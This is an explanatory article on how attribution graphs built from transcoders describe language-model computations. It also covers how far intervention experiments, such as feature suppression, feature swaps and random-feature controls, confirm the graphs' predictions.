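# How faithfully linear attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions on neural networks

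## What is an attribution graph, and what does it predict?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to produce a particular output. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, pieces of the model's internal activity and candidate outputs, and each edge has a number showing how much one node raised or lowered another's value. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in its present form in March 2025, and other groups have since released open versions. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

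Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents an attribution graph for this prompt. In the graph, a path leads from units that respond to Dallas to units for Texas, which act together with units for the idea of a capital on units that favour the word "Austin". The graph predicts that weakening the Dallas units inside the model should also weaken the Texas units and the preference for "Austin". This prediction can fail because the graph describes a simplified copy of the model, made for that one prompt, and the copy may not respond to interventions as the model does.

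### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a row of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. At each token position a transformer maintains a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, layer $\ell$ updates the stream at position $t$ in two steps:

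$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(\ell,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,t)}\right)$$

The upper line adds the outputs of the attention heads $h$, and the lower line adds the output of a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Since layers only ever add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers added at that position. This makes attribution possible, because any linear function of the stream can be split into contributions from the embedding and from each earlier output. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with one learned vector for each item in its vocabulary. The resulting scores, called logits, determine the probability of each possible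 next token.

An attention head moves information between positions. Its QK circuit computes the attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much the current position takes from each earlier one, and its OV circuit applies a fixed linear map to what it takes. The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back into the stream. Before attention or the MLP reads the stream, the model also normalises the vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. Attention patterns, MLP neurons and normalisation denominators make a transformer nonlinear. Without them, the whole network would be one linear map, and each input's contribution to the output could be calculated with simple arithmetic.

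### From neurons to features

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor nodes for a diagram of this kind. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and suspect that this is partly due to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. The usual remedy is to train a second, much wider network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature is active on few inputs, and people can often name what those inputs have in common.

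Sparse autoencoders, the best-known networks for this purpose, break an activation vector into features and rebuild the same vector from them. They do not change the MLP, so, as Dunefsky and colleagues pointed out, a feature before the MLP still affects a feature after it through many neurons, and the size of the effect depends on how each neuron responds to that input. In their example, an experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. But the experiment would not show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature would have this effect in another sentence.

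They therefore trained transcoders, which imitate the MLP. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly the feature responds, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which is added to the output in proportion to that response. Training minimises the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which keeps most features at zero on any given input. An encoder vector alone can suggest what its feature responds to. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the tokens whose embeddings best matched the encoder vector were "oglu",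 "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

Transcoder features seemed no harder to interpret than autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, an open research model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a recognisable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. The sample is too small to show which kind is easier to interpret.

A transcoder of this kind is a per-layer transcoder, or PLT: its features write only to the layer whose input they read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, instead. A CLT feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

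$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU returns its input unchanged above a learned threshold and zero below it. The reconstruction of layer 3's output sums contributions from the features in layers 1, 2 and 3, and each of these layers has its own decoder for layer 3. A PLT uses only the term from layer 3. Training fits all the layers of a CLT together by minimizing the summed reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty.

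A CLT uses more memory than a PLT with the same number of features, since it has about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters for a model of $L$ layers, but its graphs are shorter. Models often repeat and amplify one piece of information in layer after layer, and a PLT needs a new feature at each step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" the PLT graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1.

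### The local replacement model

Swap every MLP for its transcoder reconstruction and the result is a replacement model. It can run on any text, but reconstruction errors pile up from layer to layer, and even with the largest CLT for an 18-layer research model its most likely next token matched the underlying model's on only about half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore fit the copy to a single prompt. The construction, which Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe for PLTs, comes down to four operations:

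1. Run the underlying model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and its MLP outputs.
2. Put the transcoder reconstruction in place of each MLP.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the denominators, that is, treat them as constants with their recorded values.
4. At every layer and position, compute what the transcoder missed, $e = y - \hat{y}$, and add it back as a constant.

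In the local replacement model, attention heads act as fixed linear maps, and features replace the MLP neurons. We can picture the model as one large network that spans all token positions and has features as its neurons. Its only remaining nonlinear steps are the feature thresholds.

Treating attention patterns and error terms as constants limits what the graph can explain. With frozen attention, a graph can show what a head carried from one word to another but not why the head attended there. The error terms appear as error nodes, which contribute to later features and to the output like other nodes. But nobody can interpret an error node, and it has no incoming edges, so it can't be traced back to a cause.

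### How the edges get their numbers

The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error nodes and output logits. Consider a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at a later layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The edge between them is the source's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

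The decoder vector $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that describes how each number in the stream at the target's location responds to a small change at the source's location, with all the nonlinear parts frozen. Multiplying the decoder vector by $J$, and then by the encoder vector $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$, gives the amount that the target reads. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads; for a PLT it has a single term.

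The frozen Jacobian is a sum over routes. Each step of a route either leaves the vector unchanged (when it stays in the residual stream) or multiplies it by a head's attention weight and OV map (when the head carries it to another position). For PLTs, the formula for the route that stays at one position and bypasses every head reduces to an earlier one from Dunefsky and colleagues, which multiplies the source's activation by the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. Only the activation changes with the prompt, because the dot product depends only on trained weights.

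Add up all the edges that arrive at a feature and the total is its preactivation, the number to which the threshold then applies:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t} = \sum_{s} a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Any bias terms in the transcoder are added as further constants. On the original prompt this decomposition is exact, because the residual stream is a sum of contributions and the encoder applies a linear map to it.

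Only the target's preactivation is linear in its sources. If a source's activation drops by half, its contribution to the target's preactivation drops by exactly half. The target's activation changes along with the preactivation only while the preactivation stays above the threshold. Below the threshold the activation is zero, and if the JumpReLU threshold is positive, the activation jumps to zero when the preactivation falls below it. Ameisen and colleagues note that linearity strictly holds for the preactivation, although Hanna and Ameisen write at one point that the activation of any feature is linear in the nodes before it.

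Researchers compute the edges by running one backward pass through the underlying model for each target node, which yields all of that node's incoming edges. About a hundred features are active at each token position, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers then prune the graph to the nodes with the most influence on the output, which typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

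Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits with PLTs on GPT-2 small, adding the strongest contributors one step at a time. Ameisen and colleagues added the cross-layer design, the error nodes and a pruning method that takes the whole graph into account. For some time only Anthropic had the full set of tools. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) then released *circuit-tracer*, an open library that computes the graphs and runs interventions on models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open work. Training the transcoders still took a lot of compute. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) published *CLT-Forge*, software for this training, and used it to train a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight graphics processors. Published tests of attribution graphs therefore use transcoders of different designs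 and sizes, and a figure measured with one may not hold for another.

### A worked example

Suppose a graph contains three features, A, B and C, and one logit. A has activation 2 and feeds B with weight 1.5. B feeds C with weight 0.5, and C feeds the logit with weight 2. A also feeds the logit directly, with weight 0.3. B receives an additional input of 1 from elsewhere, and C receives an additional input of −1. All thresholds are 0.

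On the original prompt, the edge from A to B is 2 × 1.5 = 3, so B's preactivation and activation are both 3 + 1 = 4. The edge from B to C is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so C's activation is 2 − 1 = 1. C therefore adds 2 to the logit, and A adds 0.6 directly.

One way to predict how removing A changes the logit is to multiply the weights along each path from A to the logit and add the results. The direct path contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the path through B and C contributes 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 3, so removing A should lower the logit by 3.6.

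That cannot be right even within the local replacement model, because C was adding only 2 to the logit. Removing A lowers B to 1 and C's preactivation to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the threshold sets C to 0. The logit falls by 2.6, of which 2 comes from C and 0.6 from A. The table shows what happens as A decreases.

| Activation of A | Activation of B | Activation of C | Change in logit, paths summed | Change in logit, thresholds applied |
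|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −3.6 | −2.6 |

The two methods agree exactly until A falls to 2/3. At that point C reaches its threshold, so lowering A further has no more effect through B and C, but the sum over paths keeps subtracting as if it did.

Removing a feature can also push another feature above its threshold. Suppose feature D receives −1 from A and 0.5 from elsewhere. Its preactivation is −0.5, so it is inactive, and the graph omits it because graphs show only active features by default. If A is removed, D rises to 0.5 and begins to have downstream effects. Summing over the paths in the graph misses these effects, but rerunning the local replacement model would include them. Ameisen and colleagues report a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for well-known people and places suppress a group of "can't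 answer" features.

"What the graph predicts" can mean either of two quantities. The first comes from the edges alone, on the assumption that the intervention doesn't turn any feature on or off. The second comes from rerunning the local replacement model after the intervention, with its thresholds applied. The two are equal for small interventions and for direct effects on preactivations.

The effect in the underlying model may have a third value. That model computes with MLP neurons, whose output C only helps to reproduce on ordinary text. Suppose that, with A removed, the neurons still write half of what C represented. The logit then loses 1 along that path and 0.6 directly, a drop of 1.6. Removing A could also shift the attention patterns, or change a normalisation denominator and so rescale everything that a later layer reads. Computing the edges more carefully cannot rule this out, because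 the local replacement model's only information about how the neurons behave away from the recorded prompt is what the transcoder learned in training.

### Agreement on the unperturbed prompt

With nothing changed, the local replacement model exactly matches the underlying model in every shared activation and every logit. This match is not evidence for the graph, because it holds by construction. Both models start from the same embeddings. At each layer, the frozen attention patterns and denominators are the recorded ones, so the attention outputs agree. The MLP outputs agree because $\hat{y} + e = \hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$. The next layer therefore receives the same residual stream, and the same reasoning applies at every layer up to the logits.

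The local replacement model matches the underlying model exactly on the original prompt, however poor the transcoder is. If none of the transcoder's features ever fired and its reconstruction were always zero, the error term would equal the whole MLP output, and the match would still be exact. But the local replacement model could not predict how the MLPs respond to an intervention, because its MLPs would return their recorded outputs whatever their inputs. This failure would be visible in the graph, which would have error nodes in place of features. The problem is harder to spot when a transcoder reconstructs the MLP outputs well but responds wrongly to interventions.

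Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a complicated function with a simple one that fits it near a chosen point but drifts away from it further out. The comparison suits large interventions but somewhat overstates the replacement model's accuracy for small ones. A first-order Taylor approximation matches both the value and the slope of the function at the chosen point, while the replacement model's error term guarantees only the value. Suppose the true function is $x^2$ and the chosen point is 3, where it equals 9. The Taylor line is $9 + 6(x-3)$. A transcoder that had learned $2x$ would output 6 there and need an error term of 3 to reach 9. At $x = 2$, the true value is 4, the Taylor line gives 3, and the corrected transcoder gives 7 because its slope is 2 instead of 6. Training a transcoder to produce correct outputs over a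 large body of text encourages correct slopes but doesn't guarantee them.

Prediction therefore depends on how similarly the two models respond to a change. Ameisen and colleagues call this similarity mechanistic faithfulness. It covers the direction and size of the response, both in the output and at every layer after the change. Lindsey and colleagues use mechanistic unfaithfulness more narrowly, to mean that a graph contains a multi-step effect that does not exist in the underlying model. They distinguish this from the case where a real direct effect is outweighed by other mechanisms that the graph missed.

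So an experiment confined to the local replacement model cannot establish faithfulness. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, states that a perturbation inside the local replacement model agrees with the graph by definition. That is slightly too strong, because in the example of A, B and C the agreement fails once a feature crosses its threshold, but this failure concerns only the arithmetic of paths. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they look for support by changing features in Haiku itself.

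## How is a prediction tested by suppressing a feature?

To test a graph, researchers run the underlying model twice on the same prompt, once normally and once with a feature changed, and compare the later activations and output between runs. Because the underlying model doesn't contain transcoder features, researchers change a feature by changing the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoder assigns to it.

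Suppose feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ on the prompt, and we want to know what would happen if it were $M$ times as large. At layer $\ell$ the feature accounts for $a_s W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ of the MLP's output $y^\ell$, so we replace that output with

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\, a_s\, W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$$

Everything else in the MLP's output stays the same, including the part that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Setting $M = 0$ ablates the feature by removing its contribution. Setting $M = -1$ flips the sign of the feature's value, so the formula subtracts its original contribution twice. Values above 1 amplify the contribution. To see how other features respond, researchers apply the transcoder's encoders to the altered residual stream.

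For a per-layer transcoder, the formula applies at one layer, and the rest of the model then runs as usual. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so changing it at only one of them would test only part of an edge.

### Double counting and constrained patching

Adding the change at every layer the feature writes to, as the model runs forward, can count the feature's effect twice, so Ameisen and colleagues avoid it. In the underlying model, what one layer writes may cause what the next layer writes. Changing the earlier layer then also changes the later one, and adding the feature's change there as well doubles it. Over many layers the excess can become large.

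Suppose the MLP in layer 2 adds 2 units in some direction and the MLP in layer 3 adds 2 more. A single feature in layer 1 of the transcoder reproduces both contributions, for a total of 4. At least two kinds of underlying model could produce these contributions. In a chained model, layer 3 copies what layer 2 wrote. In a parallel model, both layers respond independently to something earlier in the stream. The table shows how the total changes in each model when we try to remove the feature.

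| Method | Chained model | Parallel model |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 2 at each layer as the model runs | −6 | −4 |
| Constrained patching over layers 2 and 3 | −4 | −4 |
| Constrained patching at layer 2 only | −4 | −2 |

In the chained model, subtracting 2 at layer 2 leaves layer 3 with nothing to copy, so layer 3's output falls to 0. Subtracting another 2 at layer 3 takes that output to −2.

Constrained patching avoids counting effects twice. Researchers compute the altered MLP outputs once, from the values recorded on the normal run, and fix the MLPs to those outputs throughout a chosen range of layers, so no MLP in the range can respond to the change. The model computes normally only after the last layer of the range, which Ameisen and colleagues call the intervention layer.

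The table also shows that no single range can include everything a feature writes and still leave the model free to respond. When the range covers both layers, the result is −4 for either model because we fixed both outputs ourselves, so the experiment can't distinguish the two models. When the range ends at layer 2, layer 3 is free to respond and the results differ, but the range leaves out whatever the feature writes later. This is why the parallel model loses only 2 of its 4 units.

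Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with features for the word "Analytics" in an 18-layer research model. According to the graph, these features affect the answer mostly through other features in layer 13 and beyond. As the end of the range moves to later layers, the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore level off before layer 13 and then shrink. Once the range includes the layers where the intermediate features write, the experiment holds those features' contributions at their original values, so the suppression can no longer act through them.

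Iterative patching allows features inside the range to change in response to the intervention. Researchers recompute each later feature that reads from the affected layers, decode the new values, and continue to the end of the range, where they put the resulting residual stream back into the model. This captures indirect effects within the range, but computes them with the transcoder instead of the model's own MLPs. Errors also build up with each round of encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider iterative patching less suitable for checking a graph. Their case studies, like those of Lindsey and colleagues, rely on constrained patching.

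### Which results could contradict the graph

Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C, which raises the logit of some word. We suppress A and find that B falls. This is weak evidence for the edge from A to B, because the result was almost guaranteed. These experiments keep the attention patterns frozen, as the graph does, so the change in what A writes reaches B through the same linear maps that the researchers used to compute the edge.

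If the intervention is at the layer where B reads, the direct effect on B is certain to match the prediction. If it is at an earlier layer, the layers in between can respond and add effects of their own, so B may deviate from the prediction. Ameisen and colleagues say that the test is almost bound to confirm direct edges. They regard the real test as whether the knock-on changes in C and the output also match the graph's predictions.

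Measuring C tests the prediction only if the model can compute B's effect on C during the experiment. Suppose A is in layer 1 and the experiment fixes MLP outputs through layer 5. A feature in layer 3 will respond to the change in A, but the experiment overwrites at least part of that feature's effect on later layers, because the outputs of layers 4 and 5 were set in advance. A diagram with a percentage beside each group of features can therefore mix guaranteed results with informative ones, and the reader needs to know the layers to tell them apart. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's final output, since these are simple to interpret and free of such artefacts.

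### Three tests of a graph

In the published case studies, researchers rarely change one feature at a time, because a graph often contains several features with nearly the same role. In the acronym example below, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three excite the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues group such features into a supernode, which they treat as one node. They group by hand, using whatever similarity matters for the prompt, because they found no automatic method that covered all their cases.

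Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph for an acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the features for each of the last three words excite features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and these excite features for "DAG". The researchers set each supernode, or group of related features, to the opposite of its original value in turn. Suppressing a word's features suppressed the features for its first letter. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features, which stand for an acronym beginning with those two letters. This second result is more informative because, in the graph, the words act on "say DA_" largely through the features for single letters.

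*Michael Jordan.* The same model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% probability. The graph has two main paths. One leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that make any sport a more likely answer, and the other leads from Michael Jordan to features about basketball. Suppressing either starting group of features had a large effect on the answer but a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected if the paths are parallel. An intervention that simply damaged the model might have reduced everything at once. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the second path also had a large effect on the answer.

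For the addition prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues report results from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the patterns were clearer than in the 18-layer model. The graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. In the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "_6 + _9" feature, which acts like an entry in an addition table and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. When they suppressed the features for either last digit, activity fell along the whole last-digit path, while the size paths stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size had the reverse effect.

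With "_6" suppressed, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. But the model doesn't consistently add the remaining digit to itself, because suppressing "_9" gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6 = 12. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. The two answers support the claim that separate paths carry the tens digit and the last digit, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted the new last digit from the graph. Directly suppressing the "_6 + _9" features spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, which also fits a loss of information about the last digit.

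### Replacing one feature with another

Suppressing a feature can show that it mattered to the answer. A more demanding test is to activate another feature in its place and check whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Dallas prompt. They first replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and found California features where the original graph had Texas features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku output "Sacramento", the capital of California.

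Damage alone would be unlikely to produce Sacramento, one specific answer out of many possible ones. The ordinary suppression results on this prompt are weaker evidence but support the same conclusion. Suppressing the Dallas features lowered the Texas features and left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and Haiku then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku name things that weren't capitals.

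Lindsey and colleagues also studied rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Haiku at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The graph connected these features to the last word of the second line. The researchers suppressed them and activated a feature for "green" at each position in the text in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break, where the plan appeared in the graph. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

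Swapping one feature for another can also test an indirect effect. The "_6 + _9" feature from the addition prompt is also active in some lists of academic references, where the model works out the publication year from a journal's volume number. In one such text, Haiku predicted 1995. Replacing the "_6 + _9" feature with one for "_9 + _9" changed the prediction to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. The lookup feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, and Lindsey and colleagues attribute most of the change to its effect on later features that represent sums.

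### How strong the evidence is

Ameisen and colleagues themselves call this validation very coarse. A graph gives a numerical prediction for every pair of features, but in the case studies researchers mostly check whether one group's activation rises or falls when they change another's. A supernode can behave as predicted even if some of its members don't, because researchers add up its members' activations. Researchers also use judgement when they group features. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not regroup features to fit the results.

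Choosing the range of layers makes the effects look larger. In the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues tried different end layers for each supernode and kept the one that lowered the answer's logit most. The reported effect on the logit is therefore closer to an upper bound than to what a reader would find at an arbitrary layer. The selection distorts the pattern of effects across other groups of features less, because the researchers did not choose the layer to produce that pattern.

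The prompts are also selected for success. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as a biased sample of successes, and report that they got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Setting a feature to zero is the most natural test of what it contributes, but it often changes the output too little. Ameisen and colleagues say they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change a prediction meaningfully. In the acronym graph, suppressing "say _A" at a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, and a larger effect appeared at −5. By the formula above, −5 subtracts six times what the feature originally contributed. Activating features that were absent from the prompt also takes large multiples. When Lindsey and colleagues changed requests for an antonym into requests for a synonym, they set the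 synonym features to 6 times their activation on a prompt that asked for a synonym. The intervention began to work at about 4 times that activation in English, French and Chinese.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features do play the roles the graph assigns to them, but that strong suppression is necessary because an intervention captures only part of the mechanism. A single feature usually contributes only part of an effect. The "say _A" group contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and "say _A" affects the answer only indirectly, through "say DA_". Constrained patching also weakens the intervention because it leaves out what a feature writes after the intervention layer. Error nodes may weaken it further. If the transcoder failed to capture some of the information about the letter A, that information remains at full strength while the experiment suppresses the feature.

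These reasons are plausible, but using strongly negative values weakens the test. If a feature has little effect at zero and a large effect at −5, the graph may correctly describe a mechanism that the feature only partly represents, or it may overstate the feature's importance. The experiment alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Features also never take negative values in normal operation, so a strongly negative value may put the model into a state that no ordinary text produces, where the transcoder's approximation of the MLPs is least reliable.

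Large changes also push other features across their thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) notes that researchers intervene on features at high strengths, while most graphs cover only the features selected as active before the intervention. It measures how an intervention changes that selection, and predicts the change from how close each feature was to the cutoff. A strong intervention may therefore test effects that the edges of such a graph don't represent.

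Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test than the case studies. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between influence and effect. This test doesn't depend on hand-made groups, but it doesn't settle whether a change in the output after a strong intervention on many features is evidence about those particular features.

### Controls with matched random features

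Researchers can answer that question with a control, an equally large intervention on features that should be irrelevant. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran this control on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using a publicly available cross-layer transcoder. To build the supernodes automatically, they had a language model write four or five short prompts for each graph about the concepts involved, then used fixed rules to group the graph's features by the words on which they were most active. On the Dallas prompt, the rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including "Texas", "capital" and "Say (Austin)".

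They test a prediction by swapping features. To change the answer from one state capital to another, they suppress the features labelled with the original city, state and capital at a factor of −2, and amplify the features for the new ones, by default at a factor of 20. A swap succeeds if the model's continuation contains the new answer or a recognisable part of it. They did the same for book authors, company founders and painters' first names.

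Each swap has a random control that uses the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside every supernode connected to the concepts. The two interventions therefore differ mainly in what the features represent. Birardi and Paulo drew three random sets per swap. In another control, they selected features in order of influence in the graph, starting with the highest, until the total influence matched that of the labelled features. The table shows the share of swaps that produced the new answer at the best strength found for each condition.

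| Domain | Swaps | Labelled features | Matched random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% (56 swaps) |

The labelled features clearly have an effect that random ones don't, but the success rates depend on a good deal of searching. For every swap, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes and kept the best, while the random condition had three draws. With all the supernodes at the default strength, the labelled features succeeded in 31.4% of swaps between capitals, 23.5% for products, 6.7% for books and 4.4% for paintings. Random features at the same setting succeeded in less than 5% of swaps in every category. For capitals, the paper reports 4.6% for single random sets but 0.7% for the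 best of several attempts, which can't both be right under one scoring rule, though both are far below the labelled result. For books and paintings, the difference at default strength rests on six and four successful swaps out of 90.

The random features removed the original answer in 83.4% of the state capital cases, compared with 92.8% for the labelled features. In the other domains they removed it more often than the labelled features did: 88.1% against 64.4% for books, 87.4% against 64.4% for products and 74.4% against 37.8% for paintings. Birardi and Paulo conclude that any sufficiently large disturbance can remove an answer, but that producing a particular new answer requires features that encode it.

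This matters for every experiment that reports only a fall in the expected answer. The comparison isn't exact, because the random condition altered many features and amplified many of them strongly, whereas Ameisen and colleagues typically reversed the sign of one supernode. Still, without a matched control we don't know how much of a fall to expect from changing an arbitrary group of features of the same size. The change from Austin to Sacramento avoids this problem, as does the finding that suppressing "sport" leaves the Michael Jordan features largely unchanged.

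A control can be misleading if it has an unfair advantage. Birardi and Paulo compared ways of choosing which features to amplify when changing the answer to Austin, starting from each of the other 49 states. Their automatic supernodes succeeded for 40 states (82%), and a public set of about 22 hand-selected features succeeded for 38. In an early version of the experiment, the 200 most influential features also achieved 82%, but this control used the supernode labels and the best subset for each swap. Without the labels, its success rate fell to 2%.

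The controls support the labels given to the features, but the swaps don't test individual edges, and one result fits poorly with the chain in the graph. On the state prompts, the graph leads from the city to the state to the capital. If changes passed along that path, swapping only the city features should often have been enough to change the answer. That swap worked in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for the state features alone and 43.6% for state and capital together. Adding the city features to those two reduced the rate to 31.5%. Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that city features encode what the model reads and the others encode what it should produce. The effect may also have been lost somewhere between the city and the answer, or a factor of 20 may have been too strong for it to carry through. After the search for a better strength, most successful swaps used factors of around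 2.4 or 6.9.

Their intervention also differs from constrained patching. It adds scaled decoder vectors to the residual stream at downstream layers, which can count an effect twice, and it leaves attention free to change. The random sets went through the same procedure, so double counting alone wouldn't explain the gap between the two conditions. But because the procedures differ, a factor of 2.4 here is not the same strength of intervention as a factor of 2.4 in constrained patching.

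*DifFRACT*, the 2026 study of an image generator, tests its graphs against controls using blind ratings of image pairs, and the results vary widely. In an experiment on reflections, intervening at layer 11 on features chosen from the graph removed the reflection and left the surface intact in 86.4% of cases, compared with 37.5% at layer 12. Intervening on control features never changed the image. The advantage over controls was much smaller when the task was to change an object's colour. Features chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% for features chosen because they were active together, and they destroyed the object less often (13.8% against 21.7%). For prompts that asked for no cat, amplifying "emptiness" features based on the graph produced images without a cat in 12.5% of cases, compared with 8.75% with no intervention. With 80 images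 in each condition, all rated by a single annotator, that is a difference of three images.

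## How well does influence in the graph predict the effect of removing a feature?

The case studies test a few groups of features at a time, but a graph can contain thousands of features, and removing each one takes a separate run of the underlying model. Influence estimates every feature's importance from the graph alone. Researchers also use it to prune the graphs that readers see, ranking nodes by their influence on the output and keeping only the highest. Ameisen et al. and Hanna and Ameisen both keep enough nodes to account for 80% of the total influence. If influence doesn't reflect which features matter in the underlying model, pruning will discard the wrong ones.

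### Adding up the paths

To compute influence, researchers first replace every edge weight with its absolute value. They then divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they sum to 1. The results form a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ with a row for each target and a column for each source:

$$\mathbf{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s'\to t}|}$$

The strength of a path is the product of the entries along it. Multiplying $\mathbf{A}$ by itself gives the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, multiplying again gives the three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is the sum of them all:

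$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \cdots = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

Here $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and the right-hand side gives the whole sum in one calculation. *SCAN* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge in a model, derives a formula for the same kind of sum, assuming the matrix has a norm below 1. This condition isn't necessary for an attribution graph because its edges only run forward through the layers, so every path ends and the series has finitely many terms.

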